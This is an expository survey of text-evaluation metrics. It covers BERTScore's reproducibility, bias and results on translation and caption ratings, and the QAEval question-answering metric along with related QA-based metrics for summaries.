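BERTScore's published results have held up better than its rivals' when others have tried to reproduce them. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran BERTScore on the 2018 WMT translations and got an average Kendall's τ of 0.354 with the human ratings, against a published 0.353. They reproduced five of seven correlations exactly for MoverScore. The other two were lower, at 0.821 instead of 0.835 and 0.717 instead of 0.746. MoverScore's developers explained privately that they had prepared the text differently for those languages, which they had not documented in their paper or code.

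The comparisons between metrics were less reliable. BaryScore, a later metric with an even more elaborate matching method, had a published correlation of 0.773 on translations from 2015, against 0.704 for MoverScore. Chen and colleagues obtained 0.764 and 0.760, so nearly all of BaryScore's advantage came from an unusually low figure for MoverScore. With the same basic BERT model, BERTScore and MoverScore tied at 0.718 on the 2017 translations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of BERT model probably matters more than the matching method, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The worst error Chen and colleagues found was in the evaluation of SentSim, a metric that adapts BERTScore to compare a translation directly with its source. The published correlations had been calculated using the wrong column of a data file. With the actual human ratings, the correlation for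 English-to-German translation dropped from 0.48 to 0.06.

Chen and colleagues then varied how the text was prepared. Removing common words, using several different lists of them, typically moved MoverScore's correlations on single translations over a range of 0.06 to 0.11, assuming an average correlation of 0.7. BERTScore was much more sensitive to this in English and Chinese, although its standard version removes no words. It was less sensitive than MoverScore to which collection of texts supplied the idf weights. These variations are larger than many reported differences between metrics, so a new metric's small lead over BERTScore may reflect only how its developers prepared the text.

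A metric built on a language model can also inherit social stereotypes from the model's training data. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests for bias on race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status, and finds significantly more on all six in popular metrics based on language models than in traditional ones. The type of metric (matching embeddings, predicting a rating directly, or calculating the text's probability under a model) had a larger effect than the choice of language model, so replacing BERT with another model is not a dependable remedy. Adding small modules to the model's layers reduced the bias, and the metrics still evaluated text well.

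## The translation and caption ratings BERTScore was first tested on

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore against human ratings of translations and image captions, but not of summaries. Their data covered 363 systems: 149 translation systems from the 2018 WMT evaluation, 202 more from 2016 and 2017, and 12 captioning systems. They mention summarization only in their discussion, where they cite two early papers by other researchers, one that used BERTScore to train a summarization model and one that used it to evaluate summaries.

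### Translations from 2018

The 2018 data has 14 language pairs: Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese, each translated into and from English. Each pair has between 5 and 16 systems. The data includes human scores for single segments, which are mostly sentences, and for whole systems. Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ for segment-level correlation, the counterpart of summary-level correlation, and Pearson's r for system-level correlation.

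BERTScore's advantage is clearest on single segments. For German to English, its F1 has a τ of 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, BERTScore orders about 22.5% of pairs of translations wrongly and BLEU about 29%. F1 beats BLEU in all 14 directions, by margins from 0.05 (English to Chinese) to 0.19 (English to Finnish). It also beats RUSE in all seven directions into English, although RUSE was trained on human ratings of earlier translations. Agreement is still modest in some directions. For Chinese to English, τ is only 0.264, so about 37% of pairs are in the wrong order.

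At the system level, BERTScore had little room to improve on BLEU. Outside the two Turkish directions, BLEU's correlations run from 0.947 to 0.995 and BERTScore's from 0.967 to 0.999. BERTScore is ahead in all 12 of these directions, which is unlikely to be luck, but never by more than 0.028. BLEU would have been nearly as good for ranking the 2018 systems.

The table shows six of the 14 directions. The last two columns come from a separate test of how often each metric picks the best of 100 systems.

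| Direction | Systems | System-level r, BLEU | System-level r, BERTScore F1 | Segment-level τ, BLEU | Segment-level τ, BERTScore F1 | Best system picked, BLEU | Best system picked, BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 16 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 | 80.3% | 82.4% |
| Finnish to English | 9 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.154 | 0.296 | 46.1% | 50.1% |
| Turkish to English | 5 | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
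| English to Chinese | 14 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 51.5% | 62.9% |
| English to Finnish | 12 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.355 | 0.546 | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| English to Turkish | 8 | 0.826 | 0.908 | 0.261 | 0.399 | 2.9% | 3.1% |

Turkish to English is the only direction in which BERTScore has a lower system-level correlation than BLEU. The correlation is 0.499 for F1, but it varies widely between variants, from 0.054 for recall to 0.791 for precision and 0.826 for F1 with idf weights. Zhang and colleagues report absolute values, so the correlation for recall could be slightly negative.

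This direction has only five systems, so a single one can change the correlation substantially. Fisher's approximation, a standard way to put a margin of error on a correlation, gives a 95% interval of about −0.68 to 0.96 for an r of 0.499, and −0.87 to 0.89 for an r of 0.054. The data are therefore consistent with BERTScore being either excellent or useless on Turkish. The segment-level result for the same direction is based on thousands of sentences, and there BERTScore's τ is twice BLEU's.

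To get more systems, Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 hybrids for each translation direction, choosing the output of a randomly selected real system for each sentence. With the hybrids, the Turkish-to-English correlation rose from 0.499 to 0.760 for F1 and from 0.054 to 0.540 for recall, but it fell from 0.826 to 0.453 for F1 with idf weights. Whether idf weighting helps therefore depends on the set of systems. The 10,000 hybrids also provide less evidence than 10,000 real systems would, because they all recombine sentences from the same five systems.

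### Picking the best system

Researchers often use a metric to decide which of several models to keep, and a metric that correlates well with human ratings over all the models may still not pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 100 hybrids at random and checked whether the one the metric scored highest also had the highest human score, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. They repeated this 100,000 times for each translation direction.

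BERTScore's F1 picked the human favourite slightly more often than BLEU in 13 of the 14 directions. Success rates depended far more on the language pair than on the metric. For German to English, BERTScore was right 82.4% of the time and BLEU 80.3%. The gap was larger for English to Estonian, at 76.3% against 61.8%. For English to Finnish, BERTScore was right only 8.2% of the time, slightly less often than BLEU, while YiSi-1, an older metric that also matches words by their embeddings, was right 23.0% of the time. For English to Turkish, F1 was right 3.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% for BERTScore's precision and 39.8% for YiSi-1.

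A low rate may be less bad than it looks, because the best and second-best of 100 hybrids can be almost equally good, and this test counts choosing the second as a complete failure. But for English-to-Turkish, using F1 instead of precision reduced the rate from more than a third to almost zero, even though F1's system-level correlation was a respectable 0.908.

### Image captions

The caption data comes from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, in which 12 systems described the same photographs. Each photograph has about five human captions as references. One human score is the percentage of a system's captions that judges considered at least as good as a human caption, and another is the percentage they could not distinguish from a human caption. The correlations below are with the first score, and those with the second are similar.

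| Metric | Pearson's r over 12 captioning systems |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall, with idf | 0.917 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.800 |
| SPICE (designed for captions) | 0.759 |
| METEOR | 0.606 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERTScore outperforms all the general-purpose metrics by large margins, but only its recall does. F1, which they recommend overall because it "performs reliably well across all the different settings", does much worse than METEOR. LEIC, which its developers trained on COCO data and which also uses the photograph, does best, at 0.939.

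Twelve systems are enough to show that recall correlates better with human ratings than precision does. The 95% intervals, approximated as before, are about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall and −0.64 to 0.50 for precision, so they do not overlap. Twelve systems are too few to establish that recall is better than CharacTER, whose interval is about 0.42 to 0.94. They also don't show whether the result would hold for other photographs or newer captioning systems.

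The best variant probably changes with the task because missing and extra content matter differently in translations and captions. A translator has to convey everything in the source and add nothing, so a good translation will have high precision and high recall. A caption writer chooses what to mention. The caption "A man outside" would have high precision for many photographs but conveys little. A caption that mentions the man's red coat and his two dogs may lose precision if the references leave out the coat, even though it is accurate and more informative. Recall is higher for captions that cover more of what people mentioned in the references. The further gain from idf weights fits this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people care more about content words when they judge captions.

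This explanation doesn't account for Turkish-to-English translation, where precision was the best unweighted variant and recall the worst, the reverse of the caption result. With only five systems, the reversal may be due to chance.

### Later results in translation

Metrics trained on human ratings soon overtook BERTScore in translation. *BLEURT* (2020) introduced one of the first successful ones, a language model fine-tuned on ratings from earlier WMT evaluations to predict the rating itself. It had the best results on the data from 2017, 2018 and 2019. COMET, a similar metric, also reads the source sentence. The organizers of WMT's yearly comparison of metrics have kept BERTScore as a baseline, so readers can follow its ranking from year to year.

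*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics on three language pairs, using ratings from professional translators and trained raters who marked each error as minor or major. It replaced Pearson's r with measures based on pairs. At the system level, a metric does well if its scores give about the same confidence as the human ratings that one system is better than another. At the segment level, its score is the share of pairs of translations of the same text on which it agrees with the raters, with ties allowed. BERTScore averaged 0.617 and ranked 18th of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU at 0.589 but well behind COMET-22 at 0.688. It also ranked below a control metric, at 0.650, that scores the candidate without using the source or the reference.

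*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) placed BERTScore in the third rank group for segments, the sixth for systems and the fourth overall, among 48 metrics and language models. Surprisingly, it ranked above COMET-22 and MetricX-25, a newer trained metric. At the segment level, the only metrics in higher groups were YiSi-1 and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. At the system level, BERTScore and BLEU tied at 0.770, while GPT-4.1, prompted to grade translations without a reference, reached 0.849.

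Lavie and colleagues could explain only part of this. Some developers tune their translation systems to score highly on trained metrics such as COMET, which inflates the systems' scores on those metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that may have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BERTScore's fell from 0.770 to 0.764. So the tuning accounts for BERTScore's lead over COMET-22 at the system level. For the segment-level results, they note that the texts were harder and longer than in earlier years, with fewer per language pair and more varied languages, but they do not settle on a cause.

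BERTScore ranked near the bottom again in the 2026 results. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces ten scores from the official findings. BERTScore averages 0.677 over eight language pairs and beats only one of the other nine metrics, a trained metric that works without a reference.

| Year | chrF | BERTScore | COMET-22 | Highest official score listed |
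|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.608 | 0.617 | 0.688 | 0.725 (a combination of metrics) |
| 2025 | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.624 | 0.698 (OpenAI's o3, with a reference) |
| 2026 | 0.746 | 0.677 | 0.736 | 0.830 (Gemini 3.6 Flash, without a reference) |

The rows are not comparable because the languages, texts, references, human ratings and measures of agreement changed. WMT (2026) announced that people would no longer translate the references from scratch, and that references would instead come from corrected machine translations or synthetic generation. A reference made by correcting one system's output may favour that system in any metric that compares wording, although chrF and COMET-22 also use the reference and did better than BERTScore. The gap between BERTScore and the best language model was largest for single segments, at 0.496 against 0.736, compared with 0.858 against 0.924 for systems.

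Although other metrics have overtaken BERTScore, researchers still use it and chrF widely to compare systems. *REBEAL* (2026) therefore includes both in its study of how metrics behave when human references are no longer the best translations available.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated that two systems' BERTScores must differ by 0.014 before one can be 80% confident that human raters would find a significant difference too. A difference of only 0.0029 is usually enough for statistical significance in BERTScore, so a statistically significant gain can still be too small for human raters to confirm.

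They also compared languages where the human reference was the best translation with languages where it ranked in the middle. BERTScore's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.148 lower for the languages with weaker references. Agreement fell about as much for the other baselines that match words or embeddings and by 0.043 for COMET-22, but it rose for several language models that use no reference. The CNN/DailyMail highlights are weak references in the same sense.

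### What carries over to summaries

Two good translations of a sentence express the same content and differ mainly in wording. The 2018 ratings show that BERTScore handles differences in wording better than BLEU, which is a good reason to try it on summaries. But two good summaries can also include different facts, so a good summary may score low only because its facts differ from those in the reference. Translation ratings include almost no such cases, so they cannot show how well BERTScore handles them.

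Length is less clearly a problem. The segments in the 2025 and 2026 translation data were paragraph-like, so they were closer in length to a short summary than the 2018 sentences were. BERTScore did well in one of those years and badly in the other.

On captions, the recommended F1 agreed only weakly with the judges, while recall agreed much better. Captions are selective, as summaries are, so recall may suit summaries too. The evidence is slim, though, because it comes from 12 systems that wrote single sentences, each scored against five references.

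In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), BERTScore ordered pairs of systems more accurately than BLEU for translation but less accurately than ROUGE for summarization. Among systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019, BERTScore put an estimated 10.2% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 14.1% for BLEU. On SummEval, it put an estimated 33.0% in the wrong order, compared with 29.6% for ROUGE.

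## QAEval: scoring a summary by the questions it can answer

BERTScore matches words, so a candidate can score well by using similar words about something else. QAEval is meant to compare facts instead, by checking which questions about the reference can be answered from the candidate.

### From reference to score

Deutsch and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. A parser finds the noun phrases in the reference, such as "several churches" and "Baghdad". Each will be the answer to one question.
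2. A version of BART writes the questions. It takes a sentence with one noun phrase marked and produces a question that the marked phrase answers. Its training data was 55,000 human-written pairs of questions and answers.
3. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, looks for the answer in the candidate. It either copies out a stretch of the text or declares the question unanswerable, whichever it calculates to be more probable.
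4. Answer verification compares the predicted answer with the expected one. Exact match gives 1 if they are the same, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters, and 0 if not. Token F1 is the ROUGE-1 F1 of the two answers. An unanswerable question scores 0.

The candidate's score is the average over all the questions:

$$\text{QAEval} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} v(a_q, \hat{a}_q)$$

Here Q is the set of questions, $a_q$ the expected answer, $\hat{a}_q$ the predicted one, and v the verification score. If there are several references, QAEval scores the candidate against each and averages the results, whereas BERTScore keeps only the highest score. With the four TAC references, a fact therefore counts once for each reference it appears in, which roughly imitates the weights of the Pyramid Method.

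Take the reference "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked" and the candidate "Gunmen attacked churches in the Iraqi capital". The reference has two noun phrases, so there are two questions. Suppose that the answering model finds the right phrase both times:

| Question | Expected answer | Predicted answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has been attacked in Baghdad? | several churches | churches | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
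| Where have several churches been attacked? | Baghdad | the Iraqi capital | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

A human would accept both answers, but exact match marks both wrong and token F1 gives partial credit for only one. ROUGE-1, which counts matching words, gives the two whole sentences an F1 of 0.43. QAEval does no better on this paraphrase because its last step also counts matching words.

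Asking questions has an advantage over matching words when a summary shares the reference's words but not its facts. "Churches in Baghdad have been rebuilt" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.77 with the same reference, but it doesn't mention an attack. Neither question can be answered from it, so QAEval should give it 0, provided the answering model marks both questions as unanswerable.

### Choosing the answers and writing the questions

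QAEval can't test for a fact that none of its questions ask about, so Deutsch and colleagues first checked how much of a reference the questions cover. They compared three ways of choosing answers: named entities (such as people, places and organizations), short noun phrases, and the longest possible noun phrases, such as "several churches in Baghdad". One of the researchers wrote 801 questions by hand for 20 TAC'08 references and matched each question to the SCU it asked about, if there was one.

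| Answers | Questions per reference | Questions that match an SCU | SCUs that at least one question matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 11.7 | 83% | 57% |
| Longest noun phrases | 17.3 | 82% | 77% |
| Short noun phrases | 28.8 | 79% | 91% |

QAEval uses the short noun phrases because of their 91% coverage. This figure somewhat overstates coverage, since an SCU counts as covered if even one question matches it. For "A Turkish novelist was arrested", the question is who was arrested, and no question covers the novelist's nationality, which the SCUs include. Token F1 happens to compensate slightly. If the candidate mentions only "a novelist", the answer gets only partial credit because "Turkish" is missing.

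About a fifth of the questions cover information that is in no SCU. For example, the annotators recorded that several churches had been attacked, but not that the attacks were in Baghdad. Deutsch and colleagues see this extra coverage as a possible advantage over the Pyramid Method. It could also be a drawback, because QAEval gives such details the same weight as the main news.

Next they compared BART's questions with the handwritten ones. The researcher had turned a sentence about a candidate called Rossi filing a lawsuit into "Who filed a lawsuit seeking a new election?" BART's question used the same words but put the dates of the lawsuit and the planned inauguration first. Most of its questions were similarly wordy, but nearly all were understandable.

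The long questions did not reduce QAEval's agreement with human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues ran QAEval with each set of questions on the summaries of 58 systems for ten TAC'08 inputs. Summary-level correlations with the responsiveness grades were nearly identical. At the system level, the generated questions had a Spearman correlation at least 0.05 higher once there were about six inputs. They found no clear pattern that would explain this, but their best guess is that the extra words help the answering model find the right place in the summary. If so, some of QAEval's success comes from keyword matching, which it was meant to avoid.

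### Finding and verifying the answers

No summarization dataset came with questions and answers, so Deutsch and colleagues trained the answering model on SQuAD 2.0, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Many of its questions have no answer in the passage, which makes it useful training for summaries that leave out much of the reference. To test the model on summaries, one researcher answered about 2,900 generated questions using the summaries of four TAC'08 systems, and about 2,300 using those of SummEval's 16 systems.

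| Measure | SQuAD 2.0 | TAC'08 | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with an answer | 50.0% | 14.2% | 36.3% |
| F1 on whether there is an answer | 92.0 | 52.4 | 75.3 |
| Exact match | 88.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Token F1 | 94.5 | 47.2 | 52.0 |
| Answers a human accepts | – | 84.3% | 86.3% |

The last three rows include only questions that both the researcher and the model considered answerable.

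The model is much worse at recognizing answerable questions in summaries than in Wikipedia passages, but part of the drop in F1 from 92.0 on SQuAD to 52.4 on TAC'08 comes from TAC'08's larger share of unanswerable questions. A model that misjudged 8% of answerable questions and 8% of unanswerable ones would have an F1 of 92 on SQuAD but only about 77 on TAC'08, where six in seven questions are unanswerable and false alarms would make up a large share of its answers. The other 25 points or so of the drop come from more frequent errors. For CNN/DailyMail, the same calculation gives 89, compared with the actual 75.3.

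Deutsch and colleagues think CNN/DailyMail is easier because the candidates resemble the references more closely. A candidate and its reference both summarize a single article, so they are more likely to express a fact in the same words.

When the model finds an answer, it is usually right. The researcher accepted 84.3% of its answers on TAC'08, but their average token F1 was only 47.2. For example, the model had to identify the event that had put Syria under pressure to withdraw its troops from Lebanon. The expected answer was "The February assassination", and the model answered "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri", which is correct but scores zero or nearly zero. This happens less on SQuAD, where both answers come from the same passage. QAEval compares phrases from two texts by different writers, so paraphrase is a problem here too.

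### How much better components might help

Deutsch and colleagues then estimated how well QAEval would agree with human judges if its answering and verification were as good as a person's. They replaced the model's answers, the token F1 scores, or both with the researcher's decisions. The figures below are summary-level Pearson correlations with responsiveness on TAC'08 and with relevance on SummEval.

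| Answers found by | Answers verified by | TAC'08 | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Token F1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Human | Token F1 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Model | Human | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Human | Human | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| *For comparison: MoverScore* | | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| *For comparison: Pyramid Method* | | 0.63 | – |

On TAC'08, each improvement raises the correlation, and the two together bring it close to the Pyramid Method's. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that QAEval has a high upper bound. But the TAC'08 figures come from four systems and ten inputs, so each figure is an average of ten correlations, each computed from four summaries. None of the differences are statistically significant.

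The SummEval figures, from 16 systems and ten articles, show no such trend. With human answers and human verification, QAEval reaches 0.22, below ROUGE-1 (0.25) and MoverScore. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that the answering model was already good enough there, and that the summaries were too similar in content to rank reliably. The references may also be part of the cause, because the SummEval experts thought poorly of the CNN/DailyMail highlights. Even a perfect check of which highlights a summary contains would not show whether it contains the right facts.

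### Trying better verification

Verification is the easier of the two steps to improve, since it only compares two short phrases. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) tests two alternatives to exact match and token F1. The first is BERTScore, which compares only the two answers but uses embeddings that reflect the surrounding text. The second is LERC, a BERT model that other researchers had trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers to a question are.

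One of the researchers judged whether the expected and predicted answers meant the same thing in 200 pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often each method agreed with those judgments, and how well QAEval agreed with human ratings of summaries when it used that method. "None" means that QAEval accepts every answer the model finds.

| Verification | Accuracy, TAC'08 | Accuracy, SummEval | System-level τ, TAC'08 | System-level τ, SummEval | Summary-level τ, TAC'08 | Summary-level τ, SummEval |
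|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Exact match | 64.5% | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Token F1 | 84.0% | 79.5% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 79.5% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| LERC | 85.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

LERC was clearly the most accurate method for judging answers on SummEval. Exact match scored 78.5% there, the same as accepting every pair would have, because Deutsch and Roth chose the cut-off that gave each method its highest accuracy. If a match is counted as correct and a mismatch as incorrect, exact match was wrong about 46% of the pairs. On TAC'08, LERC was only one point better than token F1.

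LERC scores answers more accurately, but using it made little difference to QAEval's agreement with human ratings. On SummEval, QAEval's system-level τ rose from 0.77 to 0.80, which means it put about two more of the 120 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings. On TAC'08, exact match gave the highest system-level τ despite being the least accurate at scoring answers, though its lead over LERC is not statistically significant.

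Deutsch and Roth explain this partly by the fact that a system's score is averaged over thousands of questions, so errors in verification largely cancel out. They also point out that the SummEval summaries are very faithful, with an average consistency rating of 4.7 out of 5. If a summary answers the question, the answer is nearly always right, so accepting every answer worked about as well as the best methods on SummEval. Accepting every answer would not work for systems that often get names or numbers wrong, because a summary that named the wrong winner of a match would get full credit.

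LERC is still much worse than a human at judging whether two answers match, so these results don't refute the estimate from human verification. LERC gave "paramedics" and "emergency responders" a similarity of over 0.6, where token F1 gives 0, but it gave "Barcelona" and "Luis Enrique's side" only 0.18. On the full TAC'08 data, replacing token F1 with LERC raised the summary-level Pearson correlation from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with a gain of 0.13 from human verification in the small test. Deutsch and Roth recommend reporting QAEval with both token F1 and LERC.

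### Other metrics that ask questions

*Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) introduced an earlier metric of this kind, APES. APES removes a name from the reference and checks whether a model can fill the gap from the candidate. "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL" yields three such questions, one each for Arsenal, Burnley and the EPL (the English Premier League).

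APES works only if the references contain enough names. CNN/DailyMail highlights have about six each, but the summaries in the TAC 2011 data average 0.87. Eyal and colleagues therefore tested APES on a single TAC topic, investigations and trials, where the average is 3.35. The answering model was also a weak point, since it filled only 85.5% of the gaps correctly even when given the CNN/DailyMail reference itself.

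On that one topic, Eyal and colleagues found that APES had a correlation of 0.608 with the Pyramid scores, slightly higher than the 0.599 for the best version of ROUGE. Deutsch and colleagues repeated the test on the same eight sets of articles and got 0.61 for APES but 0.73 for ROUGE-1. The results differed because Eyal and colleagues had pooled all the summaries, while Deutsch and colleagues used the usual summary-level correlation. QAEval with token F1 also reached 0.61, below ROUGE-1. With only eight sets of articles, small differences mean little.

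FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, reverse the procedure to measure faithfulness. They take their questions from the candidate and look for the answers in the source document, so they need no reference. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of a summary in which the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. A question about when she died would have a different answer in the article, and the mismatch lowers the score.

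QAGS answers each question from both the source and the candidate, then compares the two answers. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives an example in which a rugby report says Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" exposes the error. QAEval would detect it only if the reference also mentioned the try.

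Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge the faithfulness of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries. The summary-level Pearson correlation with these judgments was 0.545 for QAGS and 0.276 for BERTScore. On summaries from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reuse less of the original wording, the correlations were 0.175 and 0.025. Deutsch and Roth tested FEQA on SummEval's consistency ratings and found a correlation of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for ROUGE-2. They suspect that this result contradicts the original FEQA paper because the summaries and rating methods were different.

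Two of Wang and colleagues' further experiments also bear on QAEval:

- They varied the number of questions. With 10 questions per summary the correlation on CNN/DailyMail was 0.412, with 20 it was 0.545, and with 50 it was 0.579. QAEval asks about 110 questions per summary on TAC'08, where there are four references, but only about 14 on SummEval, where there is one.
- They tried three answering models, with token F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 from 76 to 84. The most accurate model gave the lowest correlation on CNN/DailyMail, 0.514 against 0.552 for the least accurate. The differences are small, but they are a reason to doubt that a better answering model will automatically make a better metric.

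*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) combined the two directions. It takes questions from the source and looks for answers in the candidate, which gives a kind of recall. It also takes questions from the candidate and looks for answers in the source, which gives a kind of precision. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Metric | Questions come from | Answers come from | Intended to measure |
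|---|---|---|---|
| APES | Reference (names only) | Candidate | Content quality |
| QAEval | Reference | Candidate | Content quality |
| FEQA | Candidate | Source | Faithfulness |
| QAGS | Candidate | Source and candidate | Faithfulness |
| QuestEval | Source and candidate | The other of the two | Both |

The direction of the questions affects what the score measures. On SummEval, the precision half of QuestEval correlated at 0.465 with consistency and 0.222 with relevance, while the recall half correlated at 0.305 with consistency and 0.376 with relevance.

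QuestEval uses no reference summary, so it needs another way to tell which facts in a long article matter. Scialom and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a human-written summary would answer a given question, and used its predictions to weight the questions. This raised the correlation with relevance only from 0.375 to 0.392. The weights also reflect what CNN and Daily Mail editors tended to include in their highlights, so reference summaries still have some influence on the scores.

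For recall, QuestEval does not verify the answer and instead uses the model's estimated probability that the question is answerable. Scialom and colleagues chose this because token F1 gives "ACL" a score of 0 when the expected answer is "Association for Computational Linguistics". They kept token F1 for precision, where the purpose is to catch wrong answers.

### What QAEval leaves out

Every answer in QAEval is a noun phrase, so every question is about who or what took part in an event, or where or when it happened. Deutsch and colleagues note that QAEval can't generate more abstract questions, such as what types of conflict there have been, and that a model trained on SQuAD couldn't answer them anyway.

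QAEval also never uses a verb as the answer. If the candidate were "Gunmen guarded churches in Baghdad", only the word "attacked" in the questions could prevent a false match. The answering model would have to distinguish guarding from attacking and mark both questions unanswerable, a kind of decision it often gets wrong on TAC'08.

QAEval also measures only recall. It generates no questions from the candidate, so false or irrelevant sentences don't lower the score unless they lead the answering model to a wrong answer. Longer candidates have an advantage, as they do with BERTScore's recall, but QAEval has no precision score to report alongside recall. This is a minor problem on TAC'08, where all summaries have the same length limit, but a comparison of systems that write at different lengths would favour those that write longer summaries.

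Finally, QAEval is slow. BERTScore runs its language model once on each text, while QAEval runs a large model on the candidate once for every question. At 110 questions each, the 2,784 TAC'08 summaries need about 306,000 runs. Generating the questions takes less computation, since QAEval can do it once per reference and reuse them for every system. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* says that FEQA and QAGS also require a lot of computation.

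### Later versions of the components

Some of the first improvements were to faithfulness metrics. *QAFactEval* (2021) uses LERC to verify answers and discards badly formed questions, which a model may fail to answer even if the summary is good. Q² verifies answers with a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. *TRUE* (2022) tests Q² with much larger models than the original version used.

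*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) changes the questions by building them around verbs, with a separate question for each participant in the action. In one example, the reference mentions that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine, while the candidate mentions only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The candidate gets credit for the question about what was developed, but not for the one about who developed it. An annotator who had to accept or reject the whole statement would have given it no credit. Crowd workers wrote 8,652 such questions and answers for 500 CNN/DailyMail references, about 17 for each.

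QAPyramid also replaces the separate steps of finding and verifying answers with a single judgment. A judge sees the question and its expected answer, then decides whether the candidate conveys that information in any wording. In the churches example, the judge would decide whether the candidate places the attacks in Baghdad, and "the Iraqi capital" would count. Three crowd workers judged each question for ten systems' summaries of 50 articles, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.74. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reproduced their majority decisions with an F1 of 85.0 after seeing five examples.

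The new questions have their own flaws. A noun that describes an event, such as "assassination", produces no question. Two verbs close together, as in "wants to prevent", can give a summary credit twice for one fact. All questions still have equal weight.

The fully automatic version of QAPyramid ranked the ten systems much closer to how the human QAPyramid scores did than BERTScore, with a system-level τ of 0.733 against 0.289. Part of this advantage comes from the human judges having answered the same kind of question. On SummEval's relevance ratings, automatic QAPyramid's system-level τ was −0.03 with one reference and 0.07 with several. Zhang, Wan and colleagues attribute these low correlations to the ratings, which the experts gave without seeing a reference. That can't be the whole explanation, since QAEval also depends on a reference and reached 0.77 on SummEval.

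By 2025, large language models had become a common replacement for exact match and token F1 in question answering generally. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested three language models as judges of answers, and all three matched human judgments better than the two older methods did. In *ListQA* (2026), a language model's grades matched those of human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 answers.

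Token F1 works especially badly with newer answering models, which tend to reply in sentences instead of copying a phrase. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is "Sweden" and the reply "The country is Sweden" gets a token F1 of only 0.40. On one set of questions about long conversations, changing a model's instructions raised its average token F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 because its answers became shorter. Anyone who uses a modern language model for QAEval's third step would therefore have to change the fourth as well. None of these three studies tested whether better verification makes a better metric for summaries, and Deutsch and Roth's results suggest the gain could be small.

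*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the whole procedure. To score content quality, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source document and tries to answer them from the summary. The score is the share it can answer, without using a reference summary or verifying the answers. Three evaluators found that 91.7% of the questions were about key information and 98% could be answered from the document, but only 60% of the sets of questions covered everything important. QAEval, by contrast, uses many small questions that cover nearly everything in the reference summary, including details that hardly matter.

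On SummEval, LongSumEval's content score had a Kendall correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of exactly 0.000 for QAEval on SummEval and three other datasets, and conclude that its questions and exact matching may be inadequate. A correlation of exactly zero on four datasets more likely means that QAEval gave every system the same score, perhaps because it was set up incorrectly. The result is also hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.77 that Deutsch and colleagues obtained for QAEval on the SummEval ratings. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that LongSumEval is the better metric.

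## How both metrics compare with ROUGE on rated summaries

QAEval ranks summarization systems better than ROUGE on both TAC'08 and SummEval, but on TAC'08 it is worse at ranking summaries of the same input. Deutsch and colleagues compared QAEval's scores with responsiveness grades for TAC'08 and experts' relevance grades for SummEval.

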